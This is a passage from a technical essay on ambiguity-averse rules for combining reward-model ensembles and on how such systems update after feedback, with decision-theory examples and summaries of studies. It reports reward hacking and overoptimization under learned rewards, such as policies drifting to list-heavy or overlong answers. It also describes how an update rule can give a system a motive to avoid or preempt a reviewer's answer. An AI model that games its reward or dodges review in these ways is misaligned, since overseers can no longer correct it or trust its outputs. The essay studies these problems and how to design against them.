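This capacity is supermodular, meaning that ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B). The shares P(A∪B) and P(A∩B) have the same sum as P(A) and P(B) but are at least as far apart. Since ν is a convex function of the share, its sum over the first pair is at least as large as its sum over the second.

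CVaR is therefore also a maxmin rule. Its core contains every reweighting of the models in which none receives more than 1/α times its original share. In the example, each model's original share is 0.1, so none can receive more than 0.25. The worst reweighting gives 0.25 to each of the two dissenting models and a total of 0.5 to the other eight, and the mean is again 5. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for losses instead of rewards.

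CVaR's capacity is supermodular, but CVaR is still insensitive to missing evidence because the weight it gives an event depends only on the event's probability. In Ellsberg's urn, a CVaR agent that assumes an even split gives red and black equal weight, so it is indifferent between bets I and II. No other split produces the usual choices either, just as no single probability produced them under expected utility. Under Epstein's definition, such an agent is neutral towards ambiguity, even though it likes hedges.

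In the running example, suppose each of the three candidates has probability 1/3 and α is 1/2. The blunt policy f is worth 1, as it was with the cautious capacity, but the neutral policy g is worth 3.33 instead of 3.67. CVaR lowers the value of g by allowing brevity raters to make up as much as two thirds of the pool, although the system knows that they make up one third. A survey that found an even split between accuracy and agreement would not change either value. The other four rules have the same limitation, because each depends only on the share of models behind each score, not on how well the evidence supports those shares.

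A designer can fix this by keeping the brevity raters' share at the known one third and applying CVaR only to the split between accuracy and agreement raters, which the evidence leaves open. With α at 1/2, this reproduces the cautious capacity. With α at 2/3, neither group can make up more than three quarters of the two combined, so the share p of the pool that rewards accuracy runs from 1/6 to 1/2. This gives the milder capacity, and f is worth 2.5. The designer still has to choose α, which again mixes belief with attitude.

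Löhr and colleagues add the missing part differently, using a credal set to represent uncertainty about the distribution and CVaR to guard against bad outcomes under a given distribution. Their learner builds the set from training examples that resemble the case at hand, so the set is larger where such examples are scarce. It then chooses the prediction with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set, counting only losses above a threshold. In *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, Liu and colleagues point out that the worst CVaR over a set of distributions generally cannot be written as the CVaR of a single capacity, so one capacity cannot always express the combination of CVaR and a credal set.

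Some methods use a quantile, such as the median or the third-lowest score. A quantile is also a Choquet integral, with a capacity that takes only the values 0 and 1 and is usually not supermodular. Suppose two of ten models score one answer 0, two different models score another answer 0, and all the other scores are 10. The third-lowest score is 10 for each answer. If a policy hedges by giving the two answers equally often, four models score it 5 and the rest score it 10. Hedging therefore lowers the third-lowest score from 10 to 5, although it raises the minimum from 0 to 5.

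### Penalties for disagreement

Liu and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback gives the general form of many pessimistic methods as the estimated reward minus λ times an uncertainty score, often the variance across an ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes several such methods and looks for a way to estimate uncertainty that takes less memory and computation than training and running several large reward models.

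Hahami and colleagues derive such a penalty from a contest with an adversary. The adversary can replace the ensemble's distribution P of scores with another distribution Q, but it pays β times the relative entropy of Q from P. The combined score is

the minimum, over all distributions Q, of [mean score under Q + β × (relative entropy of Q from P)].

The solution is −β × log(the average of e^(−score/β) under P), which is the entropic rule in the table. The adversary multiplies the weight of each score by e^(−score/β) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With β at 5, the two dissenters' combined weight rises from 20 per cent to about 65 per cent. The mean falls to 3.5, the penalty is 2.4, and the combined score is 5.9. A CVaR adversary can shift weight without penalty up to a limit, but no further.

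When β is very large, the adversary can barely reweight the models and the rule approaches the mean. As β falls towards zero, the rule approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the rule equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so Hahami and colleagues interpret the variance penalty as an approximation to it. In the ten-model example, the variance rule gives 6.4 instead of 5.9 because it ignores the long lower tail. At β = 1, the entropic score is 1.6 and the variance rule gives 0. At β = 0.5, the variance rule gives −8, which no reweighting of the ten models could produce because none of them scored the answer below 0.

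The variance used for these figures is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of models. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less, which would change 6.4 to 6.2. They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because five scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five scores, with a relative error of about 71 per cent.

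The entropic rule belongs to the multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for decision makers who fear that their model is wrong. It is the special case of the earlier misspecification model in which the agent takes only one distribution seriously, with β in place of λ. It ranks options exactly as an expected utility maximiser with the utility function −e^(−score/β) would, so its caution comes from the curve of that function and not from the weights of events.

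This difference matters when a developer changes the units of reward. CVaR's α is a pure fraction, but β has the same units as the scores. If every score doubles and β stays at 5, the entropic value rises only from 5.9 to 7.7, so the system becomes more cautious though the evidence has not changed. Hahami and colleagues set β by default to the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which a developer would normally rescale along with the rewards. That removes the dependence on units, but one number then controls both how far the policy may move and how cautious the system is about its reward. They acknowledge that the two settings can differ.

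Their paper also shows that having a distribution over rewards does not require pessimism. In one Bayesian treatment of the same training problem, the signs in the formula flip, so uncertainty raises the combined score. The ten-model answer would then score about 9.1, above its mean.

### One answer at a time, or the whole policy?

Most of these methods combine the scores for each answer separately. An economist would first work out what the whole policy yields under each candidate reward and then combine those totals, which can give a completely different result.

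Suppose there are two equally common prompts and two reward models, A and B. A policy's answer to the first prompt scores 10 under A and 0 under B, and its answer to the second scores 0 under A and 10 under B. Taking the minimum for each answer gives 0 both times, so the policy is worth 0. Averaging over prompts first gives 5 under each model, so the minimum is 5. A policy that scores 4 under both models on every prompt would therefore rank higher if the minimum is taken for each answer, and lower if it is taken after averaging.

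The answer-by-answer method values a policy at the average value of its answers, so it never chooses a mixed policy for the sake of hedging, even if its capacity is supermodular. If a system in the running example is blunt on half of its prompts and flattering on the rest, the cautious capacity values each answer at 1 but the policy as a whole at 4. Any supermodular capacity favours mixtures, so the whole-policy value is always at least as high as the average of the separate values.

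Working answer by answer is reasonable when the right candidate may differ from one answer to the next. For example, reward model A may be wrong about one answer and B about another, so a good average under each model guarantees little. This may be why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot did better when it took the worst case at each step. But if the uncertainty is about what one population of raters wants, the same candidate applies to every prompt, and the whole-policy calculation is the right one.

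Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, did the calculation for whole policies. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, such as one inferred from a demonstration. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

λ × (mean return of π) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return of π),

where each return is the policy's expected total reward under one sampled reward function. With λ at 1 the system ignores the tail, and with λ at 0 it looks only at the tail. The objective is a Choquet integral. Its capacity is λ times the original probability plus 1 − λ times the CVaR capacity, and it is supermodular because both parts are. Of the methods discussed here, BROIL comes closest to Choquet expected utility over candidate rewards, although its authors present it as a trade-off between risk and return.

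In one test, a factory machine passes through four stages of ageing. At each stage the system can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost, or do nothing and risk damage whose cost is usually low but occasionally very high. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1 per cent. A system that maximised the mean never replaced parts, while one that considered only the tail always replaced them in the last stage and replaced them with some probability in the second and third. Replacing parts at random hedges between two uncertain costs, which a system that scored each action separately would have no reason to do. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail for a small loss in the mean.

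The reference point also changed the cautious choice in a second test, which used a grid of white and red cells. The only demonstration stayed on white cells and did not show what to do in one corner, where the short way out crossed red. With the worst 5 per cent as the tail, the most cautious policy took a short cut through a red cell, since white cells might also carry a penalty and a longer walk would cross more of them. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red cells.

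BROIL solves a linear programme, and Brown and colleagues report that problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the same objective to continuous problems in which the system does not know in advance how its actions change the environment. Both versions share CVaR's weakness: they need a single probability distribution over rewards, and they treat a guessed distribution the same as a well-supported one.

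### What ensembles achieved

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty on language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human raters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

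They used the ensembles in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest combined score. Here all three rules improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With the minimum or the variance penalty, the quality of the chosen answer never began to fall as n rose to 12,500. With the mean, it did fall when the labels were noisy.

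In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty delayed this decline but did not prevent it on their own. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the initial policy prevented it. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times as large, which significantly reduced performance. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain why. With noisy labels, it grew about two and a half times during training against the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. The policy trained against the mean had moved towards answers that some models overrated.

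*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing resources needed to use the minimum by having several small output layers share a language model. The paper favored the minimum over the mean or a lower confidence bound, partly because the minimum is simpler.

Eisenstein and colleagues, whose reward models learned from real human preferences, were less impressed by it. In their best-of-n experiments on summaries, a larger reward model judged how often the selected summary beat one from the policy before selection:

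| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models that share their pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

The choice of rule mattered little by comparison. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on the summaries. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly in small or correlated ensembles because it uses only the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean minus the standard deviation, which does scale with the scores but is not monotone. Five scores of 0 combine to 0, but raising one of them to 10 gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, so the combined score falls to −2.

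The two studies probably got different results because the errors in their data came from different sources. Human preference data can contain a consistent preference for the wrong thing, which every member of an ensemble may learn, whereas randomly flipped labels only add noise.

Another result casts doubt on whether caution early in training helps later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data with three strengths of pull towards its starting point. They then trained each version further against the mean of three reward models, while checking its answers to school mathematics problems. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the pull grew stronger. With only three settings, though, the results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. They proposed that a strong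 pull makes the model's outputs less varied, but the measured variety was nearly the same at all three settings. The study also concerns how far a model may drift from its starting point rather than how to combine uncertain rewards.

### When all the models are wrong together

Suppose the answer that split the ensemble eight to two is worthless, but another round of training produces ten models that all give it 10. The mean, the minimum and the CVaR are now all 10. The variance is 0, so the penalty disappears, and the entropic adversary has no lower score to shift weight towards. A Choquet integral with any capacity also returns 10, because it leaves a unanimous score unchanged. Adding more models with the same error would not change these results.

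Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and the rate was similar for preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims left less room for error. In each case, the ensemble of separately pretrained models made the same error as its members.

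They explain that an ensemble can represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all its members may extrapolate in the same direction. Optimisation pushes the policy into those regions. A credal set built from the ensemble then excludes the right reward, and no attitude towards ambiguity can give that reward any influence.

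*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that reduces the influence of a reward when an ensemble's value estimates disagree or when annotators rate the same action differently. In simulated grid worlds and robot control tasks with artificial annotators, the method cut reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6 per cent. The argument for it depends on the explicit assumption that the expected size of the reward's error stays below a limit that rises with these two kinds of disagreement. A large error shared across the ensemble and the annotators breaks this assumption because it produces little disagreement. Discounting for disagreement among annotators also makes a system cautious when it knows how many people hold each view, which is a response to risk, not ambiguity.

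One way around the problem is to measure how unusual an answer is instead of how much the models disagree about it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward. This is equivalent to treating the reward as an interval that widens with the error and using its lower end, so it is a maxmin rule applied to one answer at a time. Yu and colleagues contrast this penalty with methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original model's, which penalise unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

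They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote 512 answers to each question. They trained the predictor only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether it carries over to unfamiliar questions. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct:

| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
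| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder benchmarks, the system did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the reward model. Typical answers to a mathematics problem are often right, so mathematics is a favourable setting for the method. If a model's typical answers flatter the user, the same penalty on atypical answers would favour flattery.

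Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger language model. They object that ordinary reward models may disagree only because they have learned different added constants. Their model therefore predicts the difference in reward between two answers, which has no such constant, and estimates its own uncertainty from how far the pair lies from its training data. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the stronger model acts as a judge, comparing the two answers after reasoning about them. On a hard benchmark of subtle differences in content, a leading reward model picked the better answer 46.6 per cent of the time, worse than chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 78.9 per cent of the time. For the same number of calls to the judge, sending it the uncertain pairs improved accuracy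 more than sending it random ones.

A pessimistic rule would have lowered the scores of those uncertain answers without gathering any new information about them. The judge can correct an error that a whole ensemble shares if the answer looks unusual enough to trigger a call and the judge does not make the same error.

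## Can an ambiguity-averse system learn from feedback without contradicting itself?

Asking a person or a stronger judge helps only if the system uses the answer well. An expected utility maximiser updates by Bayes' rule, giving zero probability to the candidate reward functions that the answer rules out and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. When the answer arrives, it still wants to do what it had planned to do after that answer. This consistency depends on the sure-thing principle, which ambiguity-averse agents violate.

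In the running example, suppose the lottery has picked the rater and the system may ask whether they reward agreement. The rater says no, which rules out θ3. Before the reply, a bet of 1 on "θ2 or θ3" was worth 2/3 and a bet of 1 on "θ1 or θ3" was worth 1/3. The first bet could be a long, diplomatic answer that satisfies both accuracy and agreement raters, and the second a short, flattering one that satisfies brevity and agreement raters. The system has to decide what each bet is worth now.

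### Two update rules

Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set. If a share p of the pool rewards accuracy, a rater who does not reward agreement rewards brevity with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + p). This probability falls from 1 when p is 0 to 1/3 when p is 2/3. The lowest probability of accuracy is 0, which occurs when p is 0. Maxmin values each bet at its lowest probability, so after the answer a bet on θ1 is worth 1/3 and a bet on θ2 is worth nothing.

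For a supermodular capacity ν and an event E that the system has learned, Miranda and Montes (2013), in *Coherent updating of 2-monotone previsions*, give the equivalent formula

ν(A | E) = ν(A∩E) / [ν(A∩E) + 1 − ν(A ∪ not E)].

The term 1 − ν(A ∪ not E) is the highest probability that E happens without A. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives full Bayesian updating from conditions on an agent's preferences.

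The main alternative comes from the theory of belief functions that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. The Dempster–Shafer rule is

ν(A | E) = [ν(A ∪ not E) − ν(not E)] / [1 − ν(not E)].

When the answer rules out θ3, this rule takes the mass of 2/3 that the cautious capacity places on {θ2, θ3} and moves all of it to θ2.

| Bet | Before the answer | After it, full Bayesian | After it, Dempster–Shafer |
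|---|---|---|---|
| "θ2 or θ3" | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| "θ1 or θ3" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| θ2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| θ1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the answer, the system prefers the first bet to the second. Full Bayesian updating reverses this preference. The Dempster–Shafer rule preserves it but reverses the preference between the plain bets on θ1 and θ2.

In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the Dempster–Shafer rule coincides with a maximum-likelihood rule for agents that both the Choquet and the maxmin theory can describe. The maximum-likelihood rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event its highest probability, and applies Bayes' rule to those. Here the probability of hearing "no" is 1/3 + p, which is highest at p = 2/3, so the rule keeps only that distribution and no ambiguity remains.

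If only a tenth of the pool rewards accuracy, a rater who says no has a 23 per cent chance of rewarding accuracy (0.1/(0.1 + 0.333)), but the Dempster–Shafer rule puts it at 67 per cent. The system has learned only that this rater doesn't reward agreement, and such a rater is more likely to reward brevity if the pool contains few accuracy raters. The rule would be right if the system had learned that nobody in the pool rewards agreement. Miranda and Montes set the rule aside for the related reason that the betting rates it produces are inconsistent with the earlier ones.

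After full Bayesian updating, the capacity is still supermodular, but its Choquet integral may no longer equal the lowest updated expectation. Miranda and Montes show this with a belief function over four states, which can again be brevity, accuracy, agreement and politeness. The masses are 1/8 on brevity, 1/8 on accuracy, and 1/4 on each of the three pairs that combine politeness with another candidate. Suppose feedback rules out politeness, and a policy scores 3 under brevity, 2 under accuracy and 1 under agreement. The lowest updated mean is 7/4. The updated capacity gives "brevity or accuracy" a weight of 1/2 and brevity a weight of 1/6, so the Choquet value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 5/3. This is lower than 7/4 because no single updated distribution produces both weights. A Choquet system and a maxmin system can therefore agree about every policy before the feedback and disagree afterwards.

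### Why some plan has to reverse

Once θ3 is ruled out, choosing between bets on "θ1 or θ3" and "θ2 or θ3" is the same as choosing between bets on θ1 and θ2. The system previously ranked these two pairs of bets in opposite ways, so if it now strictly prefers either bet, it has reversed one of its rankings. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses this argument to show that no theory in which an agent considers only what is still possible can preserve Ellsberg's choices.

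Compromise rules don't avoid the problem. The rule in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) shrinks the credal set part of the way towards the members that make the observation most likely, then applies Bayes' rule. In the running example, shrinking by a fraction t leaves values of p between 2t/3 and 2/3. After the answer, the system prefers θ1 if t is less than 1/4, as with full Bayesian updating, and θ2 if t is greater than 1/4, as with the Dempster–Shafer rule.

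A system that kept only the even split would give θ1 and θ2 a probability of 1/2 each after the answer. It would then be indifferent between each earlier plan and its rival, so it could stick to both plans if these were the only options. Suppose there is also a third option that scores 0.6 under both θ1 and θ2, and the same as the other two bets under θ3. Before the answer, this option is second best in both problems. To stick to its plans, the system would then need a probability of at least 0.6 for θ1 in one problem and at least 0.6 for θ2 in the other.

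In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that a theory can have any two of three properties, but not all three: full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan that looked best at the start) and consequentialism (judging the remaining options only by what can still happen).

### Evidence that widens the range

Feedback can also create ambiguity where there was none. Suppose exactly half of another pool reward accuracy and half reward agreement, so a bet on accuracy is worth 1/2. A rater from this pool has compared an accurate answer with an agreeable one. The log shows that they picked the first answer shown but doesn't show which answer came first. Let q be the unknown probability that it was the accurate one, whatever the rater's type. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this rater rewards accuracy is

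(½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × (1 − q)) = q.

If q could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the probability of accuracy. If the log had shown that the rater picked the second answer, the probability would have been 1 − q, which has the same range. This is called dilation, because the range of probabilities widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. The maximum-likelihood rule does not prevent it here, because each log entry has a probability of one half for every q, so the rule discards no value of q.

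There is a case for accepting dilation, because once the log reads "first", the rater rewards accuracy exactly when the accurate answer came first, and the system has no idea how likely that was. Yet if the system can choose between the bet and a sure 0.4, it will take the bet before reading the log and the 0.4 afterward, whatever the log contains. By its earlier valuation, reading the log loses it 0.1. It would be sensible to ignore a log that omits the accurate answer's position, but full Bayesian updating does not let the system do that.

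### When would the system pay not to hear an answer?

Suppose the system uses full Bayesian updating and correctly predicts its later choices. It can choose between a bet on "θ1 or θ3" and a bet on "θ2 or θ3", either now or after asking about agreement. If it chooses now, it takes the second bet, which it values at 2/3. If it asks first, both bets pay 1 when the answer is "yes", and it takes the first bet when the answer is "no". Asking is therefore equivalent to taking the first bet, which it currently values at 1/3, so it would give up as much as 1/3 to avoid the answer.

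Whether a system has a motive to avoid asking depends on three values, all calculated before it gets an answer. W is the value of the best option without asking, C is the value of the best plan for responding to each answer, and F is the value of the plan the system will actually follow. C is never below W, because a plan can ignore the answer. The system would give up some reward to avoid asking whenever F is below W. In Siniscalchi's terms, it trades the value of information, C − W, against the value of commitment, C − F.

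| Options | W | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| "θ1 or θ3", "θ2 or θ3" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "θ1 or θ3", θ2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Policies f, g and h | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The second row adapts an example from Siniscalchi. The answer would be worth 1/3 to a system that could commit to betting on θ2 after a "no", but this system will bet on θ1, so it gains nothing by asking. In the third row, the system can use the blunt policy f (3, 9, 0) after a "no" and the flattering policy h (3, 0, 9) after a "yes". Each is at least as good as the alternatives under every remaining candidate, so the system doesn't reverse its plan, and asking raises the value from 4, which a coin toss would give, to 7.

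A Dempster–Shafer system has the same problem with other options. If offered plain bets on θ1 and θ2, it would now choose the bet on θ1, which it values at 1/3, over the bet on θ2, which it values at 0. After a "no", it would choose the bet on θ2 instead.

The loss of 1/3 is a worst case. If the true share of accuracy raters is p, the bet on "θ2 or θ3" returns 2/3 on average and the bet on "θ1 or θ3" returns 1 − p. Asking first therefore lowers the average return by p − 1/3. This difference is zero when the split is even (p = 1/3), and asking first raises the average return when p is below 1/3. An expected utility maximiser with a definite p would never expect to lose by hearing a free answer.

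For a developer, this means partial answers need more care than complete ones. The system never has a reason to avoid a question whose answer identifies the right candidate, because it then makes the best choice whichever candidate is right. Asking whether the rater rewards brevity is also harmless in the running example, because the probability of a "yes" is known to be exactly 1/3. Problems arise when an answer separates candidates that hedge each other. In the first row of the table, the question about agreement separates θ2 and θ3, which have a known combined probability of 2/3.

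A system that anticipates this might put off asking questions, or act before a reviewer can reply. An observer could easily mistake this behavior for a wish to escape oversight, although the update rule would be causing it. The developer can remove the motive by changing how the system updates or by having it commit in advance to how it will respond to each answer.

### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid the reversals by requiring the credal set to be rectangular with respect to the information the agent will receive. A set is rectangular if you can take the probabilities of the answers from one distribution in the set, take the conditional distribution after each answer from any others, and always get a distribution that is also in the set. The system can then calculate the maxmin value backwards, finding the worst case after each answer and then the worst probabilities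 of the answers. If it uses full Bayesian updating, it won't reverse its plans when the answers arrive.

The set in the running example is not rectangular for the question about agreement. At p = 0, the probability of a "no" is 1/3. At p = 2/3, the probability of brevity after a "no" is also 1/3. Combining them gives brevity a total probability of 1/9, though the system knows that it is 1/3. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe a repair that adds distributions, which they present as the opinions of further experts, until the set is the smallest rectangular one that contains the original. Here this has drastic effects:

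| Option | Value with the original set | Value with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on "θ2 or θ3" | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bet on "θ1 or θ3" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on θ1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Policy g (3, 4, 4) | 3.67 | 3 |

The system has given up its original preference, so it no longer reverses its plan. It has also given up its one piece of firm knowledge, because the probability of brevity can now be anywhere from 1/9 to 1.

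The original set is already rectangular for the question about brevity. A "yes" has a probability of 1/3 under every distribution, and after a "no" the probability can be split between accuracy and agreement in any way. Whether a set is rectangular therefore depends on the question, so a developer who relies on this solution must know in advance what the system will ask and in what order.

Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth model, too, can combine dynamic consistency with consequentialism only under a condition much like rectangularity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that if an agent values plans by working backwards and satisfies a standard monotonicity condition, its aversion to ambiguity must stay the same when every payoff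 rises by the same amount. This rules out a system that becomes less ambiguity-averse as its guaranteed score rises.

Researchers on robust decision processes, in which a system acts over many steps, use the word rectangular for a stronger assumption about uncertain rewards. It lets the reward in each situation vary independently of the rewards elsewhere. The worst case is then easy to calculate one step at a time:

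V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of [lowest possible reward for a in s + γ × average value of the next situation],

where γ is the discount factor. If each reward simply lies between two bounds, the system plans as though every reward were at its lower bound.

This convenience removes the benefit of hedging, as happens when a developer combines an ensemble's scores one answer at a time. If one rater judges two answers and rewards either accuracy or agreement in both, one blunt answer and one flattering answer score a total of 9 either way. If what is rewarded can vary independently between the two answers, the worst-case total for the same pair is 0.

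Independence also prevents the system from learning. If the system discovers that this rater wanted accuracy the first time, the possible rewards for the second answer do not change. The assumption is therefore badly wrong for a person with stable preferences, which are what feedback is supposed to reveal.

### Keeping to a plan

Another solution is to choose the best plan at the start and follow it without reconsidering. People find this difficult, but a developer could write the plan into a system's policy. In the running example, the system would take "θ2 or θ3" whatever answer it received, so the answer could not harm it.

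Sticking to the plan has a drawback after a "no". The system then holds a bet on θ2 with a guaranteed value of 0, although a bet on θ1 with a guaranteed value of 1/3 is available. It has to ignore its current assessment and follow one it made with less information. It also needs a plan for every possible answer, and if a rater says something nobody foresaw, it again needs an update rule.

Siniscalchi prefers a weaker approach, called sophistication or consistent planning, in which the agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out. This keeps the agent from being surprised by its own later choices and places no restriction on the credal set. But it also leads a system to accept a loss to avoid hearing an answer.

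Hanany and Klibanoff preserve the agent's plan by adjusting its beliefs. Their rules apply Bayes' rule to only part of the credal set, and which part depends on the available options and the plan. In the version that preserves the most ambiguity, as Siniscalchi describes it, the agent first finds the distributions under which its plan has the highest mean. Among these, it finds the plan's lowest mean after the answer. It then updates every distribution that gives the plan at least that mean after the answer.

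A plan to bet on "θ2 or θ3" has the highest mean when p is at least 1/3, so the system keeps those values of p. After a "no", θ2 is worth 1/2 and θ1 is worth 1/3, and the system sticks to its plan. If the plan is to bet on θ1 alone, the system keeps the values of p up to 1/3, and after a "no" θ1 is worth 1/2 and θ2 is worth 0. This updating preserves both of Ellsberg's choices. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms for such rules and report that they are easy to implement.

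Siniscalchi objects that the same information then leaves different amounts of ambiguity in different problems. One can adapt his example by supposing that accuracy raters make up at most 35 per cent of the pool. After a "no", a system that had planned to bet on "θ2 or θ3" puts the probability of accuracy between 0.5 and 0.512. One that had planned to bet on θ1 alone puts it anywhere from 0 to 0.5. They heard the same rater say the same thing, and differ only in what they would have won if the answer had been "yes". (The infra-Bayesian update, which comes from research on AI alignment, also keeps track of payoffs on the branch that did not occur.)

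This makes a deployed system's beliefs hard to inspect, because a developer who wants to know what the system has learned about a rater would also have to know what it was planning at the time. If the only aim is to make the system carry out its plan, the developer can write the plan into the policy without distorting the record of what the evidence supports.

Petturiti and Vantaggi (2019), in *Modeling agent's conditional preferences under objective ambiguity in Dempster-Shafer theory*, avoid the problem by confining ambiguity to the outcome within each state, which they describe with belief functions. Their agent has an ordinary probability over states and updates it in the usual way. Applying this to candidate rewards would require a single probability for each candidate, which the evidence does not provide.

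### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that these difficulties discredit ambiguity aversion itself. They judged a choice irrational if people would be embarrassed by it once they saw everything it led to. They thought Ellsberg's choices fail this test as soon as new information can arrive, and they examined the available ways of handling the conflict.

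A naive system ignores the conflict and doesn't foresee its own reversals. Suppose it can either take the bet "θ1 or θ3" for free, or pay a small fee to hear the answer about agreement and then choose between "θ1 or θ3" and "θ2 or θ3". It pays, intending to take "θ2 or θ3". If the answer is "no", it switches to "θ1 or θ3", which it could have had without the fee. Under every candidate, it is worse off than if it had taken the free bet.

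A sophisticated system, which foresees the conflict, avoids this trap but may accept a loss to avoid information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein considered this especially odd in a theory meant to model a lack of information.

A system that sticks to its plan by adjusting its beliefs to fit it responds to sunk costs. Suppose the system must bet on θ1 or θ2, and can pay S in advance to receive 1 if the rater rewards agreement. Paying is worthwhile if S is below 1/3. At S = 0.3 the system pays, and after a "no" it bets on θ2. At S = 0.4 it doesn't pay, and after the same answer it bets on θ1. The remaining choice is the same in both cases, since the fee can't be recovered once paid.

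In his reply, Siniscalchi accepts the first point because he also regards naivety as irrational. On the second, he denies that the sophisticated agent dislikes information. It would accept any free answer if it could commit to a response, so it is paying for commitment, as a smoker might throw away cigarettes. On the third, he points out that the fee matters only because it determines which plan is best, and that a theory that lets beliefs depend on plans will produce such cases. He shares some of the discomfort, however, and thinks his own example about differing amounts of ambiguity is the stronger objection.

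Al-Najjar and Weinstein disagree most sharply with Siniscalchi about commitment. They accept that people limit their own future choices to guard against addiction, because people cannot reason an addiction away. But they argue that a model of uncertainty is different, because someone who dislikes its results can change it. Siniscalchi answers that decision theorists should study the preferences people still hold after reflecting on them, and that insisting on both dynamic consistency and consequentialism expresses a taste.

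That defence works better for people than for AI systems. A person may still feel the pull of both of Ellsberg's choices after reflection, and an economist has to accept those preferences as they are. An AI system's developers choose its update rule, and they would have to justify one that made the system accept a loss to avoid a reviewer's answer. But developers can also make the system commit to a plan in advance, which people find hard to do, so the critique doesn't prove that a designed system needs a single probability. It does show that a static rule for ranking policies is an incomplete design. The developers must also specify how the system responds to new information, and a bad choice there can undo the benefits of the ranking rule.

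### When does more feedback remove the ambiguity?

So far the system has questioned only the rater who will judge it, but it could also learn about the pool by testing other raters. Suppose it draws undecided raters at random and finds that half prefer accuracy and half prefer agreement. We would expect the range for p to narrow.

A system that starts from complete ignorance, as in the running example, never learns how the pool divides if it uses full Bayesian updating alone. Each distribution in its credal set fixes p at a single number, such as 0.1 or 0.5, and Bayes' rule cannot revise a value to which the distribution assigns probability 1. After a thousand answers, the set still contains every value strictly between 0 and 2/3.

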